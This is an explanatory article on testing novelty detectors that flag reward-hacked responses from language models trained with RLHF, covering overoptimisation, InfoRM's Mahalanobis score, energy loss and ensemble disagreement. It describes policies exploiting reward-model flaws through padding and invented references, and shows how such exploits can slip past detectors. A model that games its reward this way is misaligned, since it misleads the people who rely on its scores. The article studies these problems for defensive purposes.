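# Evaluating novelty detectors on policy-generated text without labelled outliers

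## Why a policy's own text comes without labelled outliers

Novelty detection is the task of recognising data that differ from familiar data. Machine-learning researchers more often call it out-of-distribution detection and use it mostly as a warning system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains the usual reason for this use. Neural networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data, so an unfamiliar input is a reason for caution.

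The same idea is useful in training language models. In a late stage of training, many of these models learn to write responses that a second model scores highly. The second model is trained to approximate human judgement but does so imperfectly, so training can push the language model towards bad text that scores well. A novelty detector scores each response by how much it differs from a reference set, usually responses from before this stage. If the bad text also differs from the reference set, the detector should catch it.

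Testing whether a novelty detector finds bad responses requires a set of responses in which someone has marked the bad ones. Nobody has such marks for the text a model produces during its own training, because of how that training works.

### Three stages of training

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and later work mostly keeps its three stages.

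The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3, a general language model trained on internet text, learned to imitate them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, and the resulting model is called the SFT model.

Then comes reward modelling. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, most of them written by supervised models. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. The reward model $r$ reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small, on average over the pairs:

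$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model puts one response 2 points above another, it predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher one about 88% of the time. Only differences enter the loss. The scale has no natural zero, and so no value of the reward marks the point where a response becomes bad. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.)

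In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model under training goes by the name of policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, gets a prompt, writes a response and receives the reward model's score. An algorithm called PPO then changes its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, so that the full reward is

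$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same term and gave as one of its purposes that the policy's outputs should stay close to what the reward model saw in training.

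The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in this last stage had no human labels, because the reward model scores outputs in place of human labellers. Most of the labelling is therefore finished before the policy produces the text that a detector has to judge. Developers can later collect comparisons on the new policy's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons used outputs from the supervised models.

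Best-of-$n$ sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without reinforcement learning, by drawing $n$ responses from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measure how far this moves the output distribution from the SFT model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the new distribution and its probability under the SFT model, averaged over responses from the new distribution. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The SFT model itself wrote every response that best-of-$n$ selects.

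### Overoptimisation

The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues define overoptimisation as optimising against such a proxy so hard that performance on the true objective gets worse.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

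Answer length illustrates the mechanism. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in practice, and they think such departures from the reward model's training distribution cause most of the decline in true reward. If they are right, novelty detection is sensible to try.

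Their account concerns averages over many responses, though, and so does the most careful definition of the failure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it reward hacking and define it relative to a base policy, which for language models would be the SFT model. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy had. Because the base policy sets the threshold, merely mediocre results don't count as hacking. But the definition applies to whole policies. A policy that writes nonsense one time in ten and a policy that writes slightly worse answers every time can both satisfy it, and in neither case does it identify which responses are at fault, which is necessary for testing a detector.

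### How a classifier benchmark gets its labels

Researchers who build detectors for classifiers can easily get labelled outliers by taking them from another dataset. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset. They then tested their detector with held-out IMDB reviews as the familiar text and product reviews from another dataset as the outliers. The detector used the classifier's confidence, treating low confidence as a sign that a text was an outlier.

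The design became standard. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark collection, likewise treats one whole dataset as familiar and others as outliers. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) defines the test set as pairs $(x_k, y_k)$, where the label $y_k$ records only which of the two datasets item $x_k$ came from. Every item therefore has a label without anyone having to read it.

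With labels in hand, scoring a detector is simple counting. Pick a threshold and flag everything that scores above it.

- Recall is the share of the outliers that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of the flagged items that are outliers.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the non-outliers that the detector flags.

All three depend on the threshold, but the AUROC does not. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random non-outlier. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector reached 0.95 at separating film reviews from product reviews.

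AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when outliers are rare, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that it is not ideal when the two classes differ greatly in size. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If 500 of 1,000 items are outliers, its precision is 90%. If only 10 are outliers, it catches 9 of them but also flags 99 normal items, so its precision is about 8%.

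### What breaks when the policy writes the test set

A policy's responses all come from one source, so dataset names can't be used to label outliers. Labelling the SFT model's responses familiar and the trained policy's responses foreign would only record at which stage of training each response was written.

The drift is also gradual. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence from the initial policy rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning, with no step at which the text became out of distribution. The same problem arises with images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs in stages, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. They ask whether the photographs at the 80% stage should count as out of distribution, and find no principled answer. Small shifts are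 also harder to detect. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a part-of-speech tagger for newswire text, its confidence separated tweets from newswire with an AUROC of 0.80, but separated blog posts, which are closer to newswire in style, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

Training a policy produces good changes as well as bad ones. It is meant to improve on the SFT model, and it often does. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger trained policy, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size. A test that marks all of the policy's text as outliers would reward a detector for flagging these improvements. A usable detector must not flag benign novelty, meaning responses that are unlike the reference set and at least as good as their reward indicates. Sometimes one response contains both kinds of change, such as a more complete answer with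 three paragraphs of padding.

Then there is selection. Text from a borrowed dataset was never chosen for its reward, whereas a policy's responses exist because something like them scored well. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which the proxy reward $\hat{X}$ is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. If the noise averages zero, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

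$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If true reward and scoring noise have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, and the other 2 points are noise. This noise can't by itself make the true reward fall, but it means that the scores overestimate many optimised responses, including ones that look ordinary. Best-of-n sampling is the clearest case, since it can lead to overoptimisation even though every response comes from the SFT model.

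Finally, the mix changes at every training step because each update changes the policy slightly. Labels for one checkpoint's outputs describe a model that the next few hundred updates will replace. Relabelling each time is expensive. The comparisons for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries took thousands of labeller hours. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *RH-Detect* (2026) pools material from eleven public collections of labelled exploits, each with its own labelling scheme, but such collections can't contain the responses of a policy trained after they were made.

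### Novel text, reward errors and exploits

Much of the confusion about what a detector achieves comes from running together three properties that a response can have.

- It is *novel* if it is unlike the reference set.
- It is a *reward error* if the proxy reward differs substantially from the reward it deserves.
- It is an *exploit* if it earns a high proxy reward through a flaw in the scorer and is bad by the true standard.

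An exploit is always a reward error, but some reward errors are not exploits, such as when the reward model underrates a good response or overrates a decent one. Novelty is independent of both, at least by definition. A well-argued answer in an unusual format may be novel and correctly scored, and long-windedness can be an exploit without being novel. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the improved version was shorter, their reward model preferred it only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. The reward model had this bias toward longer summaries before any policy had drifted.

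Guérin and colleagues similarly distinguish, for classifiers, between inputs outside the training distribution and inputs that the model gets wrong. A brightened photograph may be unfamiliar and still correctly classified, and an ordinary one may be misclassified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set usually contains misclassified items. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows that the AUROC formula is the same for both targets and only the labels differ. On the film reviews, however, Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score had an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting product reviews from outside the training distribution and 0.82 for detecting the classifier's own mistakes.

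For classifiers, Guérin and colleagues recommend dropping the novelty label and scoring detectors directly on the classifier's errors. This is good advice and easy to follow, because image datasets come with the correct answers. The same goal applies to reward models, but a policy's responses don't come with correct answers, so detectors for reward models need another way to be scored on errors.

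Novelty is sometimes used as a proxy for exploitation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure a response's Mahalanobis distance (its distance from the reference mean in units of the reference set's spread) and count responses beyond a statistical cutoff as reward-hacked. They support this by showing that the responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from the rest, so their evidence depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. A distance computed inside a model may not even track novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier's training had not required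 it to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

An invented example shows how much the choice of target matters. Suppose that someone has somehow established the truth about 1,000 responses from one checkpoint:

| | Exploits | Other responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Familiar | 20 | 580 | 600 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector flags the 400 novel responses and nothing else, so its AUROC against the novelty label is 1. When scored against the exploit label, it catches 60 of the 80 exploits (75% recall), and 60 of its 400 flags are correct (15% precision). Its false-positive rate is 37% (340 of 920), and its AUROC is 0.69, counting ties as half. Its flags are still informative, because a novel response is 4.5 times as likely to be an exploit as a familiar one. But a developer who suppressed every flagged response would lose 340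 acceptable responses to remove 60 exploits, and 20 exploits would remain.

A second detector might flag only 100 responses, all of them novel, including the same 60 exploits. It would miss three quarters of the novel text, so its AUROC for novelty would be only 0.63. For exploits, its recall would still be 75%, with 60% precision and an AUROC of 0.85. A benchmark that scores novelty would therefore rank the two detectors in the wrong order for catching exploits. Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on real classifiers, measuring a perfect novelty detector's precision and recall on the classifiers' errors across 27 sets of outliers and two network designs. They concluded that very good novelty results can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the best detector of errors.

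The numbers also apply to only one checkpoint. Suppose that later in training 700 of 1,000 responses are novel, and that 350 of the novel responses and 10 of the 300 familiar ones are exploits. The same perfect novelty detector now has 97% recall and 50% precision, while its AUROC has risen only from 0.69 to 0.71.

### What can stand in for the missing labels

All of these figures depend on the exploit column of the table, which in practice is blank. Researchers have tried several ways to fill it. Text from another dataset can serve as the outliers, as in the classifier benchmarks, with its origin as the label. A gold reward model, which is a second and usually larger scorer, can stand in for human judgement and give every response a "true" reward. A language-model judge can read the responses and mark those that fit a description of known exploits. Human annotators can do the same for a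 sample, at greater cost. On some tasks a program can check the answer, as in *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding benchmark with held-out tests, although its human reviewers read only the solutions that some method had flagged and so obtained a lower bound on the number of exploits. Researchers have also tried to estimate a detector's performance statistically from unlabelled scores, faulty labels or a small number of good labels.

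## How latent-space detectors score a response

A test requires both filling in the exploit column and scoring each response with the detector. The detector has to compute its score from the response before anyone knows whether the response is good.

Several detectors for reinforcement learning from human feedback compute this score in a latent space. A model represents each response internally as a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far that list is from the lists for the SFT model's responses. The meaning of this distance therefore depends on what the model has learned to represent. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model to resist overoptimisation and found that the model's internal representation could also serve as a detector.

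### How InfoRM encodes a response

An ordinary reward model uses a single linear layer to turn the language model's final hidden state, which usually has thousands of coordinates, into a reward. In InfoRM, an encoder first compresses the hidden state into a code of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small neural network, the decoder, computes the reward from the code alone.

The training objective, called an information bottleneck, determines what goes into the code. Write $T$ for the text (prompt and response together), $S$ for its code and $L$ for the labeller's ranking. The objective is

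$$\max\; I(S;L) - \lambda\, I(T;S \mid L)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large when the code predicts which response the labeller preferred. The second measures what the code still reveals about the text to someone who already knows the ranking, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that surplus. If labellers don't care whether a recipe uses grams or ounces, keeping the units in the code costs something under the second term and gains nothing under the first.

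Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so training maximises a lower bound instead. For this purpose the encoder maps each text to a small Gaussian cloud, with a mean $m_k$ and a standard deviation $c_k$ for each coordinate $k$. The code is a random draw from the cloud, $s_k = m_k + c_k\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is standard normal noise. For each labelled pair, training increases

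$$\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) - \lambda\,(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l)$$

where $g$ is the decoder and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the codes of the preferred and the rejected response. The first part is the usual reward-model loss with its sign reversed. Each KL term measures how far a text's cloud is from a standard Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(m_k^2 + c_k^2 - 1 - \ln c_k^2\right)$$

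A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise with the same distribution for every text. If a coordinate instead has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalty is about $2.3\lambda$, so training will keep it only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to offset this.

Miao and colleagues argue that the code is useful for detection because of this compression. With irrelevant detail gone, normal responses should form a compact group, and exploits should lie outside it. They regard this pattern as specific to InfoRM and don't recommend applying their detectors to the hidden states of ordinary reward models. A developer can still train the policy against another reward model and use InfoRM only to measure the policy's responses, as Miao and colleagues do in some experiments.

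### From a code to a distance

The current version of the score comes from the longer paper that Miao and colleagues released in October 2025. SFT responses serve as the reference set. The encoder turns each one into a code, and the detector computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these codes. The covariance matrix records how widely the codes spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together. A new response with code $s$ then gets the squared Mahalanobis distance

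$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

The inverse covariance divides each squared deviation by the reference variance in that direction, so a deviation of a given size counts more in directions where the reference responses hardly vary.

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25 respectively, so that $d^2 = s_1^2/4 + s_2^2/0.25$.

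| Code | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 17 | 0.0002 |
| (4, 0) | 4.0 | 4 | 0.14 |

The point (4, 0) is farther away than (2, 2) in ordinary distance, but it is only two standard deviations out, along an axis where reference responses vary a lot. The point (2, 2) is four standard deviations out along the axis where they vary little, and this contributes 16 of its total of 17.

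To get the p-values, the detector assumes that the reference codes follow a Gaussian distribution. Their squared distances then follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has coordinates, and the p-value is the probability that a reference response lies at least as far out. With two coordinates this is $e^{-d^2/2}$. Miao and colleagues flag a response as reward-hacked if its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. The share of the policy's responses that they flag is the Mahalanobis outlier proportion (they also call it a probability):

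$$\mathrm{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,p_i < 0.01\,]$$

In the example, (2, 2) counts towards the proportion and (4, 0) does not. If the Gaussian assumption held exactly, fresh SFT responses would count about 1% of the time, so that is the baseline for a policy.

Real codes have many more coordinates, which changes what the detector responds to. With 128 coordinates, a typical reference response has a squared distance of about 128, and the cutoff for $p = 0.01$ is about 168. The departure of four standard deviations that made (2, 2) an outlier adds only 16 to the typical value, for a p-value of about 0.16. A shift of 0.6 standard deviations in every coordinate adds 46, for a p-value of about 0.004. So the test is better at catching a slight change in everything than a large change in one thing, even though a policy that exploits a single flaw in its reward model might well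 produce the second kind of change.

Miao and colleagues describe two further steps in footnotes that also affect the score. One is a filter that keeps only the samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid, to enforce approximate normality because real codes are not exactly Gaussian. Cutting off the tails reduces the remaining spread, which can make other responses look more distant. For example, discarding the outermost 5% of a perfectly Gaussian reference set and refitting the covariance to the rest raises the share of fresh reference responses with a p-value below 0.01 from 1% to about 2% in two dimensions, or to about 1.4% in 128. Filtering can also remove genuine but unusual SFT responses, which are useful examples of unfamiliar but harmless text.

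The other step is an extra mapping of the codes, described as locality-preserving, that makes reward-hacked responses easier to distinguish. The detector then computes distances on the mapped codes, which a nonlinear mapping can make non-Gaussian even if the original codes were Gaussian. If labelled exploits guide the choice of mapping, a later test on similar labels will overstate how well the detector works.

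### The Cluster Separation Index

The 2024 paper used a different score, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which applies to a whole batch of policy responses at once. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups codes that lie close together and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. It sorts the policy's codes into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$. For each cluster, the method finds the centre and then the ordinary distance $\delta_i$ from this centre to the nearest SFT code. The index weights these distances by cluster size:

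$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\,\delta_i$$

Suppose 80 of 100 policy responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT code, and the other 20 form one whose centre is 6 away. The index is $80 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 6 = 160$, and three quarters of it comes from the small cluster. A batch of 200 responses with the same proportions would score 320, so the index is only comparable between batches of equal size.

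The index has no covariance matrix, but measuring distance to the nearest SFT code partly makes up for this. With 1,000 reference codes from the two-dimensional distribution above, the nearest code would typically be about 0.1 away from (4, 0) and about 0.7 away from (2, 2). Using the nearest code also makes the index fragile, because one odd SFT response near a cluster of exploits is enough to shrink that cluster's distance. DBSCAN leaves isolated points outside every cluster, so a lone exploit may not count, depending on how the implementation treats unclustered points.

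CSI's main limitation for evaluation is that it does not score individual responses, so it cannot be used to calculate an AUROC over them. Miao and colleagues intended it as an alarm for a training run, for example to decide when to stop. They acknowledge that it responds with some delay and requires running the model on test prompts.

### Energy loss in the policy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, take their measurement inside the policy instead of a reward model. For each token that the policy generates, its final layer receives one vector and outputs another. They define the energy of a vector as its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, and the energy loss as

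$$\Delta E = \lVert h^{\mathrm{in}} \rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\mathrm{out}} \rVert_1$$

averaged over the tokens of the response. If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 0.5), the norms are 6 and 2.5 and the loss is 3.5.

The score is the absolute difference between this value and the SFT model's energy loss on the same prompt. If the SFT model's loss is 2, the score in the example is 1.5. An unusually low energy loss would also raise the score, but Miao and colleagues treat the difference as an increase because they find that the loss consistently rises during reinforcement learning.

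This takes little compute. It needs no covariance matrix, and it needs no second model at scoring time because one can store the SFT values in advance. But it reduces a response to one number, and that number depends on the policy's weights, which change during training. Two checkpoints can therefore write the same answer and get different scores. InfoRM's encoder, by contrast, stays fixed while the policy trains.

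To explain why energy loss should accompany bad responses, Miao and colleagues offer a theorem about $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information between prompt and response. They treat this quantity as a measure of how relevant the response is to the prompt, and low relevance as a sign of reward hacking. The theorem bounds it by

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\tau^2}$$

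where $\tau$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the average output norm minus the average input norm. They conclude that, as long as the energy loss is below $-\alpha$, an increase in it lowers the bound and so limits relevance. Above that threshold they leave the question open.

This bound is weaker than it looks. Since $\alpha$ is defined as minus the average energy loss, the expectation in the bound is the variance of the energy loss. If training raised the loss by the same amount for every prompt, the bound would not change. The proof also has a gap, because it replaces a conditional density with 1 even though that density is an infinitely tall spike. A second theorem, which uses only the output norm, avoids the first problem but makes the same replacement. The case for energy loss as a detector therefore rests on its observed association with reward hacking, as labelled by GPT-4.

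### Disagreement within a reward-model ensemble

It is also possible to score a response without looking at a latent space, by asking how much several reward models disagree about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train five reward models on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differs, which changes the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. If the models give a response the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, with average $\bar{R}$, their disagreement is the variance

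$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar{R}\big)^2$$

Rewards of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 have a variance of 0.004. Rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the same average but a variance of 2. Coste and colleagues use the variance to penalise the policy, not to flag responses. In one of their methods, the policy's reward is the average minus a multiple of the variance. With a multiplier of 0.5, the two responses would receive rewards of about 2 and 1. Another method uses the lowest of the five rewards, which is 1.9 for the first response and 0 for the second.

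The training data serve as the reference set, although they don't appear in the formula. Five models that learned from the same comparisons should agree on text similar to those comparisons and may disagree on unfamiliar text. They can also agree and be wrong. If all five share a bias towards length, for example, the variance for a padded answer stays small. Taking the lowest of the five rewards doesn't help either, because it protects the policy only if at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. Models that differ only in their seed still have a lot in common, including the pretrained model they all started from.

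The variance is also hard to compare across prompts, because the training loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Each member can therefore add its own arbitrary constant to its rewards for each prompt, so members that rank every answer to a prompt identically can still have a high variance. A detector could remove most of this effect by subtracting from each member's reward the average reward that member gives to some reference responses to the same prompt.

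### Why distance might track reward error

None of these scores contains information about the true reward, so we need a reason to expect a connection. Miao and colleagues derive a connection for the Mahalanobis distance from pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises the lowest reward still plausible given the data.

They start by assuming that the reward is linear in the code, so that it equals $w^\top s$ for some vector of weights $w$. Reward modelling produces an estimate $\hat{w}$ of the true weights $w^*$. A set of labelled comparisons determines the weights well in directions where the two responses in a pair often differed, and poorly in directions where they rarely did. A standard result in the theory of preference learning makes this precise by placing $w^*$ inside an ellipsoid around the estimate:

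$$(w^* - \hat{w})^\top A\,(w^* - \hat{w}) \le B, \qquad A = \sum_i (s_{w,i} - s_{l,i})(s_{w,i} - s_{l,i})^\top$$

Here $s_{w,i}$ and $s_{l,i}$ are the codes of the preferred and the rejected response in pair $i$, and $B$ is some constant.

The next step replaces $A$ with $\Sigma$, the covariance of the SFT codes. If both responses in every pair are independent draws from the SFT model, and the codes have mean zero, then $A$ is proportional to $\Sigma$, and $B$ can absorb the constant of proportionality. The resulting ellipsoid is wide in the directions where SFT responses vary little.

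What is the worst that the true weights could imply for a particular response? Because the reward has no natural zero, it makes sense to ask by how much the response beats the average reference response. The error in this quantity is $(w-\hat{w})^\top(s-\mu)$, which is also the product of $\Sigma^{1/2}(w-\hat{w})$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}(s-\mu)$. The first vector has length at most $\sqrt{B}$, and the second has length $d$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their product can't be lower than $-\sqrt{B}\,d$, and for some weights in the ellipsoid it reaches that value. So

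$$\min_{w}\; w^\top(s-\mu) = \hat{w}^\top(s-\mu) - \sqrt{B}\,d$$

The worst-case reward is the estimated reward minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. (Miao and colleagues derive the penalty for distance from the origin and move the centre to $\mu$ at the end.)

In the two-dimensional example, with estimated weights (0.5, 1) and $\sqrt{B} = 0.5$, the ellipsoid allows the first weight to be wrong by up to 0.25 and the second by up to 1. The second limit is larger because reference responses varied so little in that coordinate. The point (2, 2) has an estimated reward of 3 and a penalty of 2.06, which leaves 0.94. The point (4, 0) has an estimated reward of 2 and a penalty of 1, which leaves 1, so a pessimist prefers it.

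Miao and colleagues also use the distance this way during training. They subtract $\gamma d$ from the reward of every response, and recommend $\gamma = 0.1$. For detection, the derivation shows that, under several assumptions, the reward error is at most $\sqrt{B}\,d$ in either direction. Large errors therefore require large distances, but a distant response may be overrated, underrated or scored correctly.

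- *The reward is linear in the code.* InfoRM's actual decoder is a neural network with more than one layer, so its errors need not grow in proportion to distance.
- *The code contains everything that matters to the true reward.* Otherwise no choice of weights is correct, and $w^*$ does not exist.
- *The comparisons come from the SFT model.* In the experiments, the SFT model learned from ShareGPT conversations, while the reward model learned from a separate set of comparisons published by Anthropic.
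- *The two responses in a pair are independent.* In practice they answer the same prompt, so whatever the prompt contributes to both codes cancels out of the difference. The SFT covariance, by contrast, includes variation between prompts. A direction in which codes vary mainly by topic can therefore look well explored even if the comparisons reveal little about its weight, and an off-topic answer may move in just such a direction.

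The claim that the training penalty is equivalent to pessimism also contains a mathematical error. The pessimistic objective uses the single set of weights that is worst for the policy's average reward. Miao and colleagues take the worst weights for each response separately and treat the result as equal to that objective, but in general it is only a lower bound. Suppose half of a policy's codes are at (0, 2) and half at (0, −2). Any error in the weights cancels in the average, so the original objective has no penalty, even though each response is four standard deviations out. The error matters less for a detector, which has to score responses one at a time.

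### Two ways the argument fails

An exploit can have a familiar code. Suppose labellers rarely checked references, so that invented ones were as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones. Encoding the difference would then not help predict the labellers' preferences, and the bottleneck would penalise it. If the policy later learns to invent references, its answers may get the same codes as well-sourced ones. For example, an answer with the code (1, 0.2) has a squared distance of 0.41 and a p-value of 0.81, so the detector doesn't flag it. The decoder computes the reward from the code alone, so the answer gets as high a reward as a well-sourced one. The image classifier that could not tell dogs from cats had the same problem, but here the compression that should make exploits stand out can also hide them. Penalising distance during training could make this worse, because exploits with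 familiar codes escape the penalty.

The detector can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging a harmless change along a low-variance direction. Suppose the SFT model almost always sounds confident, and the second coordinate records how openly an answer admits uncertainty. Reinforcement learning then teaches the policy to admit uncertainty where it should, and this coordinate moves from 0 to 2. The squared distance is 16 and the p-value is about 0.0003, so the detector flags the answer as reward-hacked. But if people value such honesty about as much as the reward model predicts, there is no reward error. The distance is large because the SFT model produced few examples of this behaviour, and using the distance as a training penalty would discourage the policy from improving.

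## Tests on outliers borrowed from other datasets

The easiest way to test a detector is to mix text from another dataset with held-out reference text and label each item by its source, as classifier benchmarks do.

### Harmful requests as outliers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a detector on prompts to an assistant, using outliers from a separate collection. Ordinary requests for help served as the reference set, and the detector had to pick out attempts to provoke harmful replies without having seen any.

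The detector computes two squared Mahalanobis distances for a prompt's activations at one layer of a language model. The first uses the full covariance matrix, and the second uses only the variances on its diagonal. The score is the first distance minus the second. At the best layer of a model with 52 billion parameters, this score gave an AUROC of about 0.85.

The subtraction can give optimised text a low score even when it lies far from the reference mean. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The point (1, −1) breaks the correlation and scores 20 − 2 = 18. The point (3, 3) follows the correlation but lies farther out. Its ordinary squared distance is 9.5, enough to make it an outlier at the 0.01 level, but its score is 9.5 − 18 = −8.5, below the reference mean's score of 0. If one coordinate tracked length and the other apparent thoroughness, a policy that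 inflated both together would produce answers that looked more familiar than the average answer. A test on harmful requests is unlikely to reveal this problem.

Bai and colleagues also gave the detector a few outliers in advance. Ten harmful prompts raised the AUROC to 0.94, and with ten examples even a model of 13 million parameters reached 0.86. But the ten came from the same collection as the test items, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognize that collection.

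The same doubt applies to the whole design, since harmful requests differ from helpful ones in topic and tone as well as in harm. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the method as detecting anything that isn't helpfulness data. They also score prompts, whereas an exploit is a response and can answer an ordinary prompt.

Later work uses the same design on a larger scale. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) embed each text with three sentence encoders and compare it with its neighbours in a reference set of about 40,000 safe instructions. One version of their detector reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on three collections of hate speech. On BeaverTails and XSTest, whose prompts read more like ordinary requests to an assistant, their two versions score only 0.58 to 0.73. The harmful items come from each benchmark and the safe ones from the instruction collections,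 so the difference in source alone could explain much of the 0.99. Their multilingual results have the same problem. With an English reference set, the AUROC for toxic prompts is about 0.98 in each of 14 languages, but a toxic German prompt also differs from a safe English one in language.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much worse a detector performs when it never sees outliers. Across six language models, the Mahalanobis distance from safe text separated unsafe text with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91. A simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99.

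### Translated responses and a reward model

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) addressed reward errors more directly in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took an open reward model and the human comparisons of summaries published by Stiennon and colleagues, and machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. If translation preserves which summary is better, the original human labels still apply, so one can measure directly how often the reward model scores the worse summary higher.

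They also measured calibration. The reward model's confidence in a pair is the probability it assigns to the summary it scores higher. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of pairs with similar confidence.

| Translated text | Reward accuracy | Calibration error | Detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
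| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

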